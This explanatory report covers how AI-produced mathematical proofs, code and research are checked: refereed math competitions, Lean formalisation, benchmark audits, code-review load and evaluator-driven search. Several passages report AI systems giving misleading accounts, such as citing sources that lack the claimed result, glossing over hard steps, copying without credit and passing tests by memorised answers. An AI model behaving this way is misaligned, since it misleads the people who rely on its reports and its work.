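In the team's own runs, AI models wrote a confident proof for every problem, but only two of the proofs were correct, according to Scientific American's *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*. One of those two was nearly identical to an existing proof. OpenAI entered an unreleased model. On the day the team revealed the answers, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, thought six of the model's ten proofs had a high chance of being correct. Six days later, OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) put the number at five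 or more. The company had changed its mind about problem 2 after reading the organisers' commentary and other mathematicians' analysis.

OpenAI's staff had also suggested strategies to the model, asked it to expand some proofs after experts commented, and picked the best of several attempts, so these results don't show what the model could do alone. Across all entrants, AI systems solved at least six of the ten problems, but the organisers found some solutions "nearly impossible to vet", according to the Harvard Mathematics Department.

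For a second round in June, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026, *First Proof Second Batch*) ran four AI systems themselves and recruited 30 specialists to referee the resulting 39 proofs. Two or three referees read each proof without knowing which system had written it, and rated it as essentially flawless, in need of minor revisions, in need of major revisions, or rejected. Referees classed an error as minor if a competent specialist's correction would not itself need checking, and a proof with only minor errors passed.

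For seven of the ten problems, at least one system produced a passing proof. One proof, about a randomly disturbed heat equation, took a different approach from the human solution and impressed the referees. The bad proofs were time-consuming to referee because the systems tended to work out routine steps in great detail and gloss over the hardest ones, sometimes by appealing to "standard arguments" or citing papers that don't contain the claimed result.

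In one proof about a probability inequality, a key lemma was false, and referees had to construct a counterexample to show this. The AI had presented the lemma as a consequence of published work, but the cited sources don't seem to contain it. On another problem, a system tried to prove the opposite of the true answer and spent most of its proof verifying a hypothesis it didn't need. Several correct proofs of a result about Möbius bands copied phrases and labels from an earlier paper by the problem's author, Richard Schwartz, either without citing it or without crediting its argument.

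The referees met for two days. If they did all their work there, the 30 of them spent a total of 60 working days on 39 proofs, or about a day and a half on each. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro wrote its ten attempts for $117, or about $12 each. Even at a modest daily wage, checking an attempt therefore cost many times more than generating it. Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, told Howlett that grading AI proofs was "kind of a painful, thankless task". The conditions for refereeing were good, since the proofs were at most 12 pages long, the organisers paid the referees, and somebody already knew the answer to every problem.

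In the October round, a wrong proof received a negative score and a missing one received zero, so a system did better by submitting nothing than by giving referees a wrong proof to check. First Proof (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's public model, solved seven problems, and that ProofCouncil, an academic team's program that combines several companies' models, solved nine. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reported that Siege, Anthropic's entry, declined five problems, which left referees five fewer proofs to check. Of the five proofs it submitted, three were correct and two failed.

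| Round in 2026 | Who checked the proofs | Problems solved by at least one system | Best single system |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Volunteers in an open discussion | At least 6 of 10 | At least 5, by OpenAI's own estimate |
| June | Two or three referees per proof | 7 of 10 | 6 or 7, depending on a borderline case |
| October | Two or three referees per proof | 10 of 10 | 9 |

The rise in scores probably reflects real progress, but *From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns against pooling results from the June and October rounds, because both the problems and the scoring changed. Better proofs weren't always easier to read. In October, the reviewers gave a third of ProofCouncil's answers negative scores for exposition.

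Referee reports may eventually help automate refereeing. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) describes a test of AI proof checkers, built from the June reports, that contains 13 flawed proofs and 3 correct ones. Because the reports record where each error lies, the test can distinguish a checker that found the real flaw from one that guessed. The test has too few correct proofs to measure how often a checker wrongly rejects one.

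### The Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to fluids, and people use them to design aircraft and forecast weather. Like the Riemann Hypothesis, they are the subject of a Clay Institute prize, in this case for settling whether a flow that starts smooth always stays smooth or its speed can grow without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), published on 8 September, announced that an unreleased model had found a flow that breaks down in this way.

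OpenAI set groups of AI agents to work on different versions of the problem. Nearly 100 agents first solved a related question about the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity, in about 50 hours. The company then moved more agents to Navier–Stokes, gave them the Euler solution and passed useful ideas between groups. The successful group ran about 10,000 agents at once and finished about 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to produce and check a Lean version. The prose paper is more than 120 pages long. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026), mathematicians' confidence in the result came from the Lean check.

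The official prize problem has four versions, and proving any one of them settles it. Versions A and B state that a flow with no outside force always stays smooth. Versions C and D state that a flow can break down under some smooth outside force. OpenAI's system proved C and D.

A breakdown under an outside force doesn't show that a fluid left to itself can break down, because A and C could both be true. The fluid in OpenAI's solution starts at rest and would never move without the force. It is therefore fair to object that the proof doesn't settle whether the equations can fail without an outside force.

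The Clay Institute's statement of the problem does allow a force, and OpenAI did not use an infinite one to cause the breakdown. The hard part was making the fluid's own motion produce the unlimited speed, with huge terms in the equations cancelling so precisely that only a smooth force remains. OpenAI therefore solved the official problem and left the unforced one open. Lean can't determine whether the official problem was the right one to ask.

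Mathematicians also argued about where the method came from. As Howlett reports in *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa developed the forcing method. Tristan Buckmaster had just used it on the Euler equations with Levent Alpöge, who later announced the Riemann proof. Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had heard of his and Alpöge's progress and adopted their method. OpenAI denies using their work but acknowledges that they solved the forced Euler problem first.

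### Where the Lean code and the paper differ

Bastounis and colleagues compared OpenAI's paper with its Lean code and found that the two prove different intermediate results. One example is Lemma 8.6, about an equation Nφ = F on a square that repeats in both directions. N takes the derivative of φ in one fixed direction, F is known, and the task is to find φ and bound its size. Write ‖G‖ᵣ for the largest value that a function G or any of its derivatives up to order r reaches. The two estimates are:

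- Paper: ‖φ‖ₘ ≤ Cₘ ‖F‖ₘ₊₄
- Lean: ‖φ‖ₘ ≤ Kₘ ‖F‖ₘ₊₅

Cₘ and Kₘ are constants that don't depend on F. The Lean estimate is weaker because it needs control of one more derivative of F.

The difference comes from how each proof adds up an infinite series. F is a sum of waves, each with a frequency k made of two whole numbers. Solving for φ divides each wave by a number that can be as small as about 1/(1 + |k|), so the wave can grow by a factor of about 1 + |k|. Taking m derivatives multiplies it by up to about |k|ᵐ. If F has m + 4 bounded derivatives, its waves shrink at least as fast as (1 + |k|) to the power −(m + 4). After both steps, they still shrink at least as fast as (1 + |k|) to the power −(m + 4) + m + 1 = −3.

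In two dimensions, the sum of (1 + |k|)⁻³ over all frequencies is finite, which is all the paper's estimate needs. The Lean proof starts from m + 5 derivatives and ends with the power −4, whose sum is also finite. Both estimates therefore hold, but the Lean code doesn't prove the paper's version, so the evidence for that version is the calculation with the power −3.

The other detailed example is a step showing that two solutions must have the same velocity. The paper bounds a pressure term using only the size of the difference between the two velocities. The bound in Lean also involves the gradient of that difference, so neither bound simply replaces the other. The paper relies on a published theorem about an operation on functions (the Riesz transform), while the Lean proof goes through another setting where the necessary fact is easy to prove. That may have been simpler for the AI than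 formalising the published theorem.

Such differences arise from how AI systems formalise proofs. The system starts with a prose proof and a theorem already stated in Lean. It writes a Lean proof, using the prose as a guide, and revises it until Lean accepts it. No step checks whether the final proof follows the prose. If the prose contains an error, the system has to find a different proof to succeed. Bastounis and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra the faulty polynomial proof above and asked it to write the proof in Lean. The model returned a valid proof with the correct factorisation.

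Lean therefore verifies the theorem but not the prose proof. Bastounis and colleagues argue that OpenAI's prose proof should go through the same peer review as any other paper, though they do not claim that the proof is wrong.

### Can a program translate proofs faithfully?

Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no program can translate every mathematical text faithfully. Suppose a textbook author picks a polynomial p with whole-number coefficients and defines n as the smallest natural number for which p(n, x₁, …, xₖ) = 0 has no solution in natural numbers x₁ to xₖ. The author then sets r = 1/(n + 1) and remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. The algebra is trivial, but the remark makes sense only if n exists. If the equation has a solution whatever natural number replaces n, neither n nor r is defined, and a faithful translator should refuse to translate the remark.

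No program can decide in general whether n exists. This follows from work on Hilbert's tenth problem, which showed that no procedure can tell, for every polynomial equation, whether it has whole-number solutions. The question about n is harder still, because with nine or more unknowns, even a machine that could tell whether any program halts couldn't always answer it.

Lean gives no warning in such cases. If p is x₁ + x₂ − n, the equation always has the solution x₁ = n and x₂ = 0, so no smallest exception exists. But the Mathlib function for the smallest number in a set returns 0 when the set is empty. A careless translation therefore sets n to 0 and r to 1, and Lean accepts the remark even though the author's definition picks out no number.

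This result is about a translator that handles every possible text, so it resembles Wentworth's argument about programs that halt. Mathematicians normally prove that an object exists before they use it, and a translator can require that proof or return the text to its author. Bastounis and colleagues expect a trustworthy translator to leave some texts untranslated. The theorem rules out a perfect translator, but it doesn't show how often a good one would fail on ordinary papers.

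Meta's experience is better evidence that translation is a practical problem. In spring 2026 the company announced that AI had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into about 500,000 lines of Lean, with other AI systems doing most of the checks for faithfulness. Lean users soon disputed that the translations were faithful. Meta had counted 56% of the target statements in one book as formalised, but a reader who went through them couldn't find one without a fatal error, even though all of that code had compiled.

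AI can also help find mismatches. When Bastounis and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra about the two Navier–Stokes passages, it described each discrepancy in a little over three minutes. But they had told it where to look, and confirming the answers by hand took much longer.

The mismatches matter little to somebody who only wants to know whether the forced equations can break down, but a mathematician who wants to cite Lemma 8.6 or reuse its method should check that Lean proves the same estimate or work through the prose proof. In September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, made a related complaint in a declaration that Bastounis and colleagues quote. They wrote that solving problems is only a proxy for understanding, which would make a certified theorem with an unreliable explanation an incomplete result.

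OpenAI says it doesn't intend to claim the Clay prize. The theorem has a Lean proof, but the prose still needs the ordinary refereeing that Bastounis and colleagues recommend.

### From one counterexample to 722 manuscripts

A single AI result can get careful attention from the best people in its field. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that a model had disproved Paul Erdős's unit-distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among n points in the plane can be one unit apart. Erdős thought this number grows only slightly faster than n. A counterexample has to be an infinite family of point sets with more such pairs, so someone has to read the proof, because measuring one drawing isn't enough. Tim Gowers, a Fields medallist, said he would recommend the proof to the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, without hesitation, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says its next model, Astra,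 has solved ten open problems*.

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 math manuscripts. *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* (International Business Times) reports that the company had posed about 4,000 problems to an unreleased model and kept the results it judged significant. The average result used about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. OpenAI grouped the papers into 372 families of related results and acknowledged that papers without formal proofs may contain errors.

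About 252 of the 290 results with Lean code have code that states the paper's main theorem. If each result is a separate manuscript, Lean has checked the main theorem in 35% of the released manuscripts, though someone still has to read the formal statements. About 432 manuscripts have no Lean code, and only a reader can find their mistakes.

thezvi reports in *New Math from OpenAI* that OpenAI soon withdrew three manuscripts, none of which had Lean proofs. That is under 1% of the unformalised papers, but it is a minimum, because errors are found only in papers that somebody has read closely. In the October round of First Proof, the best system got one problem in ten wrong. At that rate, about 43 of the 432 papers would be faulty. The true figure could be lower, because OpenAI used a stronger model and selected the results, or higher, because these problems were open and many were harder.

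Nobody has taken responsibility for refereeing all the manuscripts. OpenAI consulted the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence, an independent panel of mathematicians formed in September, but the panel has not endorsed the findings. The manuscripts are in a public repository with a procedure for revisions, so checking depends on which specialists choose to read which papers.

One of the most prominent manuscripts claims that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros whose real part exceeds 7/8. The Lean proof of the full Riemann Hypothesis in November implies this, so mathematicians can accept the result without reading the manuscript. A number theorist who wants to apply its method to other functions still has to check the argument line by line.

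## Software and machine-learning experiments checked by running them

A programmer can run a program and see what it does, whereas mathematicians have to read or formalise a proof before they can rely on it. A test automates this by running the program on one input and comparing the output with an answer worked out in advance. A test suite, or collection of tests, often takes only minutes to run and works on any number of candidate programs, but it tries only some of the inputs that a program could receive.

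### A function that passes its tests

Suppose a programmer asks an AI system for a function that recognises leap years and checks it with three tests:

```python
def is_leap(year):
    return year % 4 == 0

assert is_leap(2024) == True
assert is_leap(2023) == False
assert is_leap(2000) == True
```

The expression `year % 4` is the remainder after dividing the year by 4, so the function returns True for every multiple of 4. All three tests pass. But under the specification, the exact rule that the function should follow, a century year is a leap year only if it is a multiple of 400. The function returns True for 1900, which was not a leap year. The third test doesn't catch this error because the century year it uses, 2000, is a multiple of 400.

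A leap-year function that only checks whether the year is divisible by 4 is wrong for 3 years in every 400. If the programmer tested it on 100 random years, all the tests would pass with probability (397/400)¹⁰⁰, or about 47%. A test of the year 1900 would catch the mistake, so a good test suite depends on somebody guessing where the mistakes are. Trying every input is rarely possible. A function of two 64-bit numbers has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ inputs, and a computer running a billion tests a second would need about 10²² years to try them all.

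Attackers look for inputs that a program's tests missed. Programmers try to find them first by fuzzing, which means feeding the program huge numbers of random inputs and watching for crashes. The compression library zlib already had a fuzzing tool when the security company Trail of Bits asked GPT-5.5-Cyber, an OpenAI model, to build better ones. According to Trail of Bits' *GPT-5.5-Cyber built a zlib fuzzing lab in a day* (2026), the most successful new tool found bugs that appear only when the operating system temporarily stops accepting data. The old tool sent random data to the same functions but never created that situation.

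### Proving that a program meets its specification

Formal verification covers every input by proving a theorem about the program. For the leap-year function, the theorem would be that it returns True for exactly the leap years under the calendar rule. Nobody could prove this, because the function is wrong for 1900. But if the programmer had specified that every fourth year is a leap year, a proof assistant like Lean would accept a proof that the function meets the specification, and the function would still be wrong.

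*A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero, 2026) describes this problem in cryptographic software. Its tools translate the programs into Lean and AI systems write the proofs, so the engineers' main task is designing the specification.

The data-compression library lean-zip shows how much a proof can cover. Kim Morrison, a Lean developer, built it with Anthropic's Claude Code in about 660 sessions over two months. According to *My Lean 4 Experience and the Future of Software* (2026), its main theorem guarantees that compressing any input under 1 GiB and then decompressing it returns the original data exactly. Taken alone, this theorem would also hold for a library that never made the data smaller. A later fuzzing campaign of 105 million runs found no memory vulnerabilities in the library, but it found a bug in the software that runs Lean programs and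 a way to disable lean-zip through an unverified part.

The largest recent industrial example is Amazon's Nitro Isolation Engine, a small program that stops one customer's virtual machine from reading or changing another's data on a shared cloud server. Saidi announced in *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* that it was available on all of Amazon's Graviton5 servers. Chong, Dockins and colleagues report about 330,000 lines of models and proofs in Isabelle/HOL, another proof assistant. The proofs establish that the verified operations behave as specified and keep each customer's data private and intact.

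These guarantees assume that the hardware and the compiler work correctly. They cover the core operations for starting, running and shutting down a virtual machine, but not yet the management of attached devices. According to Amazon Science's *Isabelle/HOL*, specifications of the processor, the code and the security properties make up much of the proof. People have to judge whether those specifications are right.

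Amazon Science's *EC2’s formally verified “isolation engine” provides mathematical assurance of virtual-machine isolation* compares the size of the proof to that of seL4, an operating-system kernel. The original seL4 proof took about 20 person-years, according to *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (2026). That is only a rough guide to the effort needed for the isolation engine's proof, because the two teams verified different programs, years apart.

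*Formally Verified Cloud-Scale Authorization* reports that Amazon spent four years on AuthV2, the program that decides whether a request to its cloud has permission to go ahead. One third of the effort went into the specification, proofs and implementation, and another third into compilation. The rest went into testing and validation, which the project still needed despite the formal proof.

AI is making such proofs easier to produce. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) describes how one specialist, directing AI agents in evenings and weekends, built and verified a small system in five weeks, from the application down to the chip design. The paper treats this as evidence that an expert, at least, can do it, but cautions that AI has reduced the work of producing proofs without by itself making them easier to trust. *LLM-Assisted Verification in Dafny* (2026) sets out a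 ten-step method for another verification language, in which a human likewise reviews what the AI is trying to prove.

### Auditing the tests

Most software has no formal specification, so programmers rely on tests, and so do the companies that measure how well AI systems write code. SWE-bench Verified, for years the best-known benchmark of this kind, contains 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. For each problem, the model receives a description of a real fault and the code from before anyone fixed it. The model writes a fix without seeing the tests. It succeeds if the tests that used to fail now pass and the tests that used to pass still do.

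Three experts screened each problem in SWE-bench Verified for unfair tests before the benchmark's release in 2024, and Epoch AI, a research organisation, later estimated its error rate at 5% to 10%. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reported an audit of 138 problems that one of its models had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). Those 82 make up 16% of the whole benchmark, even though the audit did not examine the other 362 problems.

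In 49 of the 82, the tests required one particular way of writing the fix. For example, one set of tests imported a function named `get_annotation`, a name the problem description never mentioned, so a correct fix that used any other name would fail. In another 26, the tests checked for behaviour that the description left out. One description covered a single fault in a modular arithmetic function, but its tests came from a change that fixed three.

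The benchmark also had the opposite problem, since models could pass by remembering the answers. OpenAI found that every leading model it tested could reproduce either the original fix or specific details of the description for some problems. Given a short hint about one problem, GPT-5.2 wrote the exact change the human programmer had made.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. AI agents supervised by a researcher counted 200 broken tasks, and a group of software engineers counted 249. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an independent audit on LessWrong, put the share of unsolvable tasks at 15% to 24%. Evidently, even people who read the tests closely disagree about which ones are fair.

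Most of these faults make tests reject correct programs, which lowers s, the share of true candidates that a check accepts. Tests that cover too little are more dangerous because they accept wrong programs, which raises α. The audit of SWE-bench Verified was unlikely to find many of these tests because it examined only problems that models often failed. On SWE-bench Pro, low coverage was the most common fault in 9.4% of all tasks according to the engineers, and in 4.1% according to the AI-assisted review.

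The best models now pass 80.3% of SWE-bench Pro, or 587 tasks. If 30% of the tasks are broken, only about 512 are sound, so at least 75 of the passes must be on broken tasks. The tests may have been too lenient, or the models may have guessed or remembered what the tests required.

Running the tests is cheap, but the two audits of their quality needed more than 2,200 individual reviews by engineers, with five or six reviewers per problem.

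### What project maintainers would accept

Even a fair test suite does not check everything programmers care about, such as whether the next person can understand and change the code. METR, a non-profit organisation that measures AI capabilities, therefore asked the software's maintainers to review AI-written fixes. *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) covers 296 fixes to three projects from SWE-bench Verified. Four maintainers decided whether they would accept each fix, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written it.

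The maintainers also judged 47 human-written fixes that the projects had previously accepted, and this time they accepted only 68%. METR used that figure as the baseline, so if maintainers accepted 34% of a model's fixes, for example, METR counted that as 50%. Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have turned down about half of the AI fixes that passed the tests.

Of the half that were rejected, some failed to solve the problem or broke other code, but others were correct and were only verbose or out of keeping with the project's style. The models had one attempt each, whereas a human programmer would normally revise a fix after comments. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the share rejected may be lower today. The 68% baseline also suggests that human review is inconsistent, because the maintainers rejected almost a third of the changes that their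 own projects had once approved.

### Too much code to review

Programmers usually submit a change as a pull request, which a colleague reads before merging it into the shared code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines how this review changed at a mid-sized software company. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a target of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

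The company reached its target in the tenth month. By then, the total number of pull requests had grown 3.1-fold, but the number of people reviewing them had grown only 1.5-fold. The share that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. Applying these shares to the growth in volume gives rough counts for every 100 pull requests that the company used to handle:

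| Pull requests | Before the target | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 100 | 310 |
| Reviewed by at least one human | 89 | 211 |
| Human reviewer wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
| No human review | 11 | 99 |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | 19 | 260 |

Human reviewers did more work than before, but the number of changes no human reviewed rose about ninefold. Many of the extra human reviews were approvals without a comment, so it is unclear whether the reviewers read the code carefully.

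He et al. cite two measures as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that undo an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature to the same project in the two weeks after merging an AI-written change. These measures count only faults that somebody noticed soon after the merge, so a security hole or a tangled design could remain hidden for years. The company also had many new projects and unlimited AI budgets, so its output may have grown more than it would elsewhere.

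*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source AI projects. By the end of the study, AI tools had visibly helped to write 17% of pull requests. People reviewed about 80% of the other pull requests, and the rate for AI-assisted ones was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. The gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor, so a few heavy users may account for it. The review rate for "fleet operators" fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

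AI-written changes may also take more work to review. He and colleagues found that AI-written changes spent about 20% longer in review than comparable changes, but did not go through more rounds of revision. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites a larger analysis of 278,790 review conversations, in which reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code.

In interviews with 24 developers who review a lot of code, *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) found that their review load could lead to fatigue and to shallow or skipped reviews. Many found AI reviewers helpful, for example in deciding which changes needed their attention. The company StrongDM's instructions to AI agents include the rule "Code must not be reviewed by humans."

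### Machine-learning experiments

Machine-learning researchers also check ideas by running code. They change how a model learns, train it and get a score, often within hours. Anyone with the code and enough computing power can repeat the experiment and see whether they get the same score. But papers usually make a broader claim, such as that one method is better than another. Whether the score supports that claim depends on the choice of data, the number of repeated runs and how hard the researchers tried to make the rival method work.

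Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested whether AI agents can do both parts of this work. They took the central questions from two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One question was how to describe and control the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables is receiving data unlike the data it learned from. An agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 got six days for each question, $3,000 of model use, and access to graphics processors and the open web. Researchers from the original teams then graded its papers as conference reviewers would.

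The agents did all the engineering, which included repairing crashing machines, running hundreds of experiments and supplying a script that reproduced every result. On Zong and Zhang's scale, the papers would pass the check of running the original code. But the researchers rejected both, giving the persona paper 2 out of 6 and the paper on tables 1 out of 6.

Their objections were mostly about what the results meant. In the second project, the agent tried six ways of detecting unfamiliar data from the model's internal workings. When they failed, it concluded that no such signal would help. Viet Nguyen, one of the original researchers, called this "a huge leap, a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy". It is the same mistake as trusting the leap-year function after three tests, except that nobody can list all the signals a researcher might try. In the persona project, the agent compared its method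 with a rival that had the same training budget, and the result overturned the paper's main claim. Without that comparison, the agent's earlier scores would still have been reproducible.

The agents could also ask AI reviewers for criticism. Their own reviewing program never recommended acceptance in any round, and it raised many of the same faults as the human experts. The agents responded by adding caveats instead of rethinking the research, partly because the reviews listed fatal faults alongside minor ones. Both papers were bad, so the experiment can't distinguish a reviewer that recognises bad research from one that rejects everything. In the formula for checking, α looks low but s is unknown.

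Human review of machine-learning papers is also unreliable. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS sent some submissions to two separate committees, which disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. Kirgis and colleagues report that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the conference had repeated the review. A company could therefore generate many papers, submit them all and announce only the acceptances. The original researchers were better judges because they had spent months on the same questions. But such grading takes experts days, so the study covers only two papers.

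The graders knew an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. A second run of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra produced nearly all the same failures, so the choice of model doesn't seem to explain them, though newer models might do better. Twelve collaborators had made predictions beforehand, and their median estimate was a 30% chance that a paper would earn at least a weak acceptance. Nine of the eleven who answered another question expected, wrongly, that the agents would get stuck on technical errors.

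Agents have done much better on research tasks with one fixed score. Kirgis and colleagues list several cases in which agents beat human experts, including speeding up the training of a small language model.

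## Discoveries scored by an automatic evaluator

An evaluator is a program that scores attempts at a task without human judgment. Software tests usually return only pass or fail, but many evaluators return a number, so an AI system can detect small improvements and build on them.

### The search loop

Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023), in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, introduced FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system that searches for programs that generate answers, and tried it on the cap set problem. The problem is to find, for each n, the largest cap set, which is a collection of n-digit strings of 0s, 1s and 2s in which no three different strings add up to all zeros. Strings are added digit by digit, with 3 counting as 0, 4 as 1 and so on. For n = 2, the strings 00, 01, 10 and 11 form a cap set. Including 02 would spoil it, because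 00 + 01 + 02 = 03, which counts as 00.

For n = 8 there are 6,561 strings and far too many possible collections to try them all. Checking one collection takes only a few lines of Python:

```python
def evaluate(cap):
    for x in cap:
        for y in cap:
            if x != y:
                z = tuple((-a - b) % 3 for a, b in zip(x, y))
                if z in cap:
                    return None    # three strings add up to zero
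    return len(cap)
```

For any two strings x and y, only one string z makes x + y + z equal zero. The program computes z for each pair and looks for it in the set. If it never finds z in the set, the score is the size of the set. A set of 512 strings needs about 262,000 of these steps, which take a laptop about a second.

A person writes the evaluator and a simple starting program. The system then runs this loop:

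```
database = [starting program]
repeat:
    parents = a few high-scoring programs from the database
    child   = language_model(parents)
    score   = evaluate(output of child)
    if child ran in time and its output is valid:
        add child and its score to the database
return the highest-scoring program
```

For cap sets, the person also supplied a fixed skeleton, which adds strings one at a time in order of priority and skips any string that would break the rule. The language model wrote only the function that sets the priorities. Each prompt contained two earlier versions of that function, sorted by score, and the model had to write a third.

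To avoid getting stuck improving one mediocre idea, FunSearch kept several separate groups of programs. Every four hours it deleted the half whose best programs scored lowest, and restarted each deleted group with a top program from a surviving one. The model wrote on the order of a million programs in the experiments. Most were useless, but each of these wasted only the computing time needed to write and score it.

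AlphaEvolve (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, May 2025) runs the same loop as FunSearch with stronger language models. It can change whole files of code in any programming language, and it needs thousands of model samples where FunSearch needed millions. The evaluator can take hours, and it can test each program on easy cases first so that bad ones fail early.

AlphaEvolve often writes programs that search for an answer, rather than programs that produce one directly, as FunSearch does. Each program gets a fixed time, such as 1,000 seconds, to improve the best construction so far, and is scored on the quality of what it finds. One slow call to a language model can therefore produce a program that quickly searches millions of candidates.

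### A construction proves a bound

A construction is an explicit object, such as a list of strings or an arrangement of points. A cap set of 512 strings proves that the largest cap set for n = 8 has at least 512 strings. The list is its own certificate, in the sense used in earlier sections, so the proof holds no matter who or what produced the list.

The same reasoning works for some problems about continuous functions. Take a function f that is never negative and is zero outside the interval from −1/4 to 1/4. Compute

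R(f) = max over t of ∫ f(t − x) f(x) dx, divided by (∫ f(x) dx)²

The problem is to find how small R(f) can be. If f is 1 throughout the interval, the largest value of the top integral and the area under f are both 1/2, so R = (1/2)/(1/4) = 2, and the answer is at most 2. A better function gives π/2, about 1.571, which mathematicians once conjectured to be the best possible. Later they found a function that gives 1.50992. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) report in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* that AlphaEvolve lowered this to 1.5032. Beating the old bound could cost as little as a few dollars in language-model use.

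A method for multiplying matrices is also a construction. The schoolbook method for two 4×4 matrices uses 64 multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2×2 matrices with 7 multiplications instead of 8, and applying his method twice multiplies 4×4 matrices with 7 × 7 = 49. AlphaEvolve found a method that uses 48 for 4×4 matrices of complex numbers.

A method for multiplying two 4×4 matrices can be written as a list of 48 products. Each product multiplies a weighted sum of entries from one matrix by a weighted sum of entries from the other, and each entry of the answer is a weighted sum of the products. A program checks the method by confirming that the weights satisfy 4,096 equations, one for each combination of an entry from the first matrix, an entry from the second and an entry of the answer (16 × 16 × 16).

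The method also applies to large matrices cut into blocks, where the saving of one multiplication in 49 compounds with each round of cutting. Multiplying two 1,024 × 1,024 matrices takes five rounds, so the count falls from 49⁵ to 48⁵, a drop of about 10%.

### Records and what became of them

Another test was the kissing number, the largest number of non-overlapping spheres that can touch a central sphere of the same size. It is 6 for circles in the plane and 12 in three dimensions. As with cap sets, an explicit arrangement proves a lower bound.

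| Problem | Record before | AI system's result | Since then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest cap set, n = 8 | 496 | 512 (FunSearch) | Still the record in November 2026 |
| Growth rate of cap sets, lower bound | 2.2180 | 2.2202 (FunSearch) | Beaten by 2.2203 in 2025 |
| Multiplications for two 4×4 matrices | 49 | 48, with complex numbers (AlphaEvolve) | Matched in 2025 without complex numbers |
| Kissing number in 11 dimensions, lower bound | 592 | 593 (AlphaEvolve) | Beaten by 604 in 2026 |

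FunSearch found a cap set of 512 strings in 4 of 140 runs. *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024) gives the old record as 496. Mathematicians have since built on FunSearch's result. *Large caps in F₃⁹ and F₃¹¹* (2026) describes a cap set for n = 9 that contains two copies of FunSearch's set, up to a change of coordinates, with a layer of 80 strings between them. It has 1,104 strings, and the previous record was 1,082.

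The growth rate in the table describes how quickly the largest cap set grows with n. Joining every string in one cap set to every string in another gives a cap set of longer strings, so the 512 strings for n = 8 yield a cap set of 512² strings for n = 16. Repeating this shows that if a cap set has s strings of length n, the growth rate is at least the nth root of s.

FunSearch reached its better bound of 2.2202 with human help, using a more elaborate way of combining cap sets. The researchers read one of the programs, noticed that it treated the digits symmetrically, and restricted the next search to symmetric solutions. *X-evolve* (2025) then raised the bound to 2.2203. *A Constructive Lower Bound for the Growth Constant of Ternary Cap Sets* (2026) cites a further lower bound that the mathematician Eric Naslund announced in September 2026.

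*A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (2025) gives a 4×4 method that avoids complex numbers, which is useful because multiplying two complex numbers takes several ordinary multiplications. *New lower bounds for kissing numbers in dimensions 25–31* (2026) reports that AI agents working together on a platform called EinsteinArena raised the lower bound on the kissing number in 11 dimensions to 604.

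Novikov and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 mathematical problems. It matched the best known construction on about 75% of them and beat it on about 20%, so it fell short on roughly 5%. For many of the matches, the best known construction may already be optimal.

The later study by Georgiev and colleagues covers 67 problems and includes the failures. AlphaEvolve again matched the best known result in most cases and beat it in several. Setting up a problem usually took a few hours at most. The study also shows how much the results depended on expert advice. One problem is to find a small set of whole numbers whose differences include every number from 1 to n. AlphaEvolve couldn't beat the best known ratio of 2.6571 (lower is better) until the researchers gave it code for a classical construction, after which it reached 2.6390.

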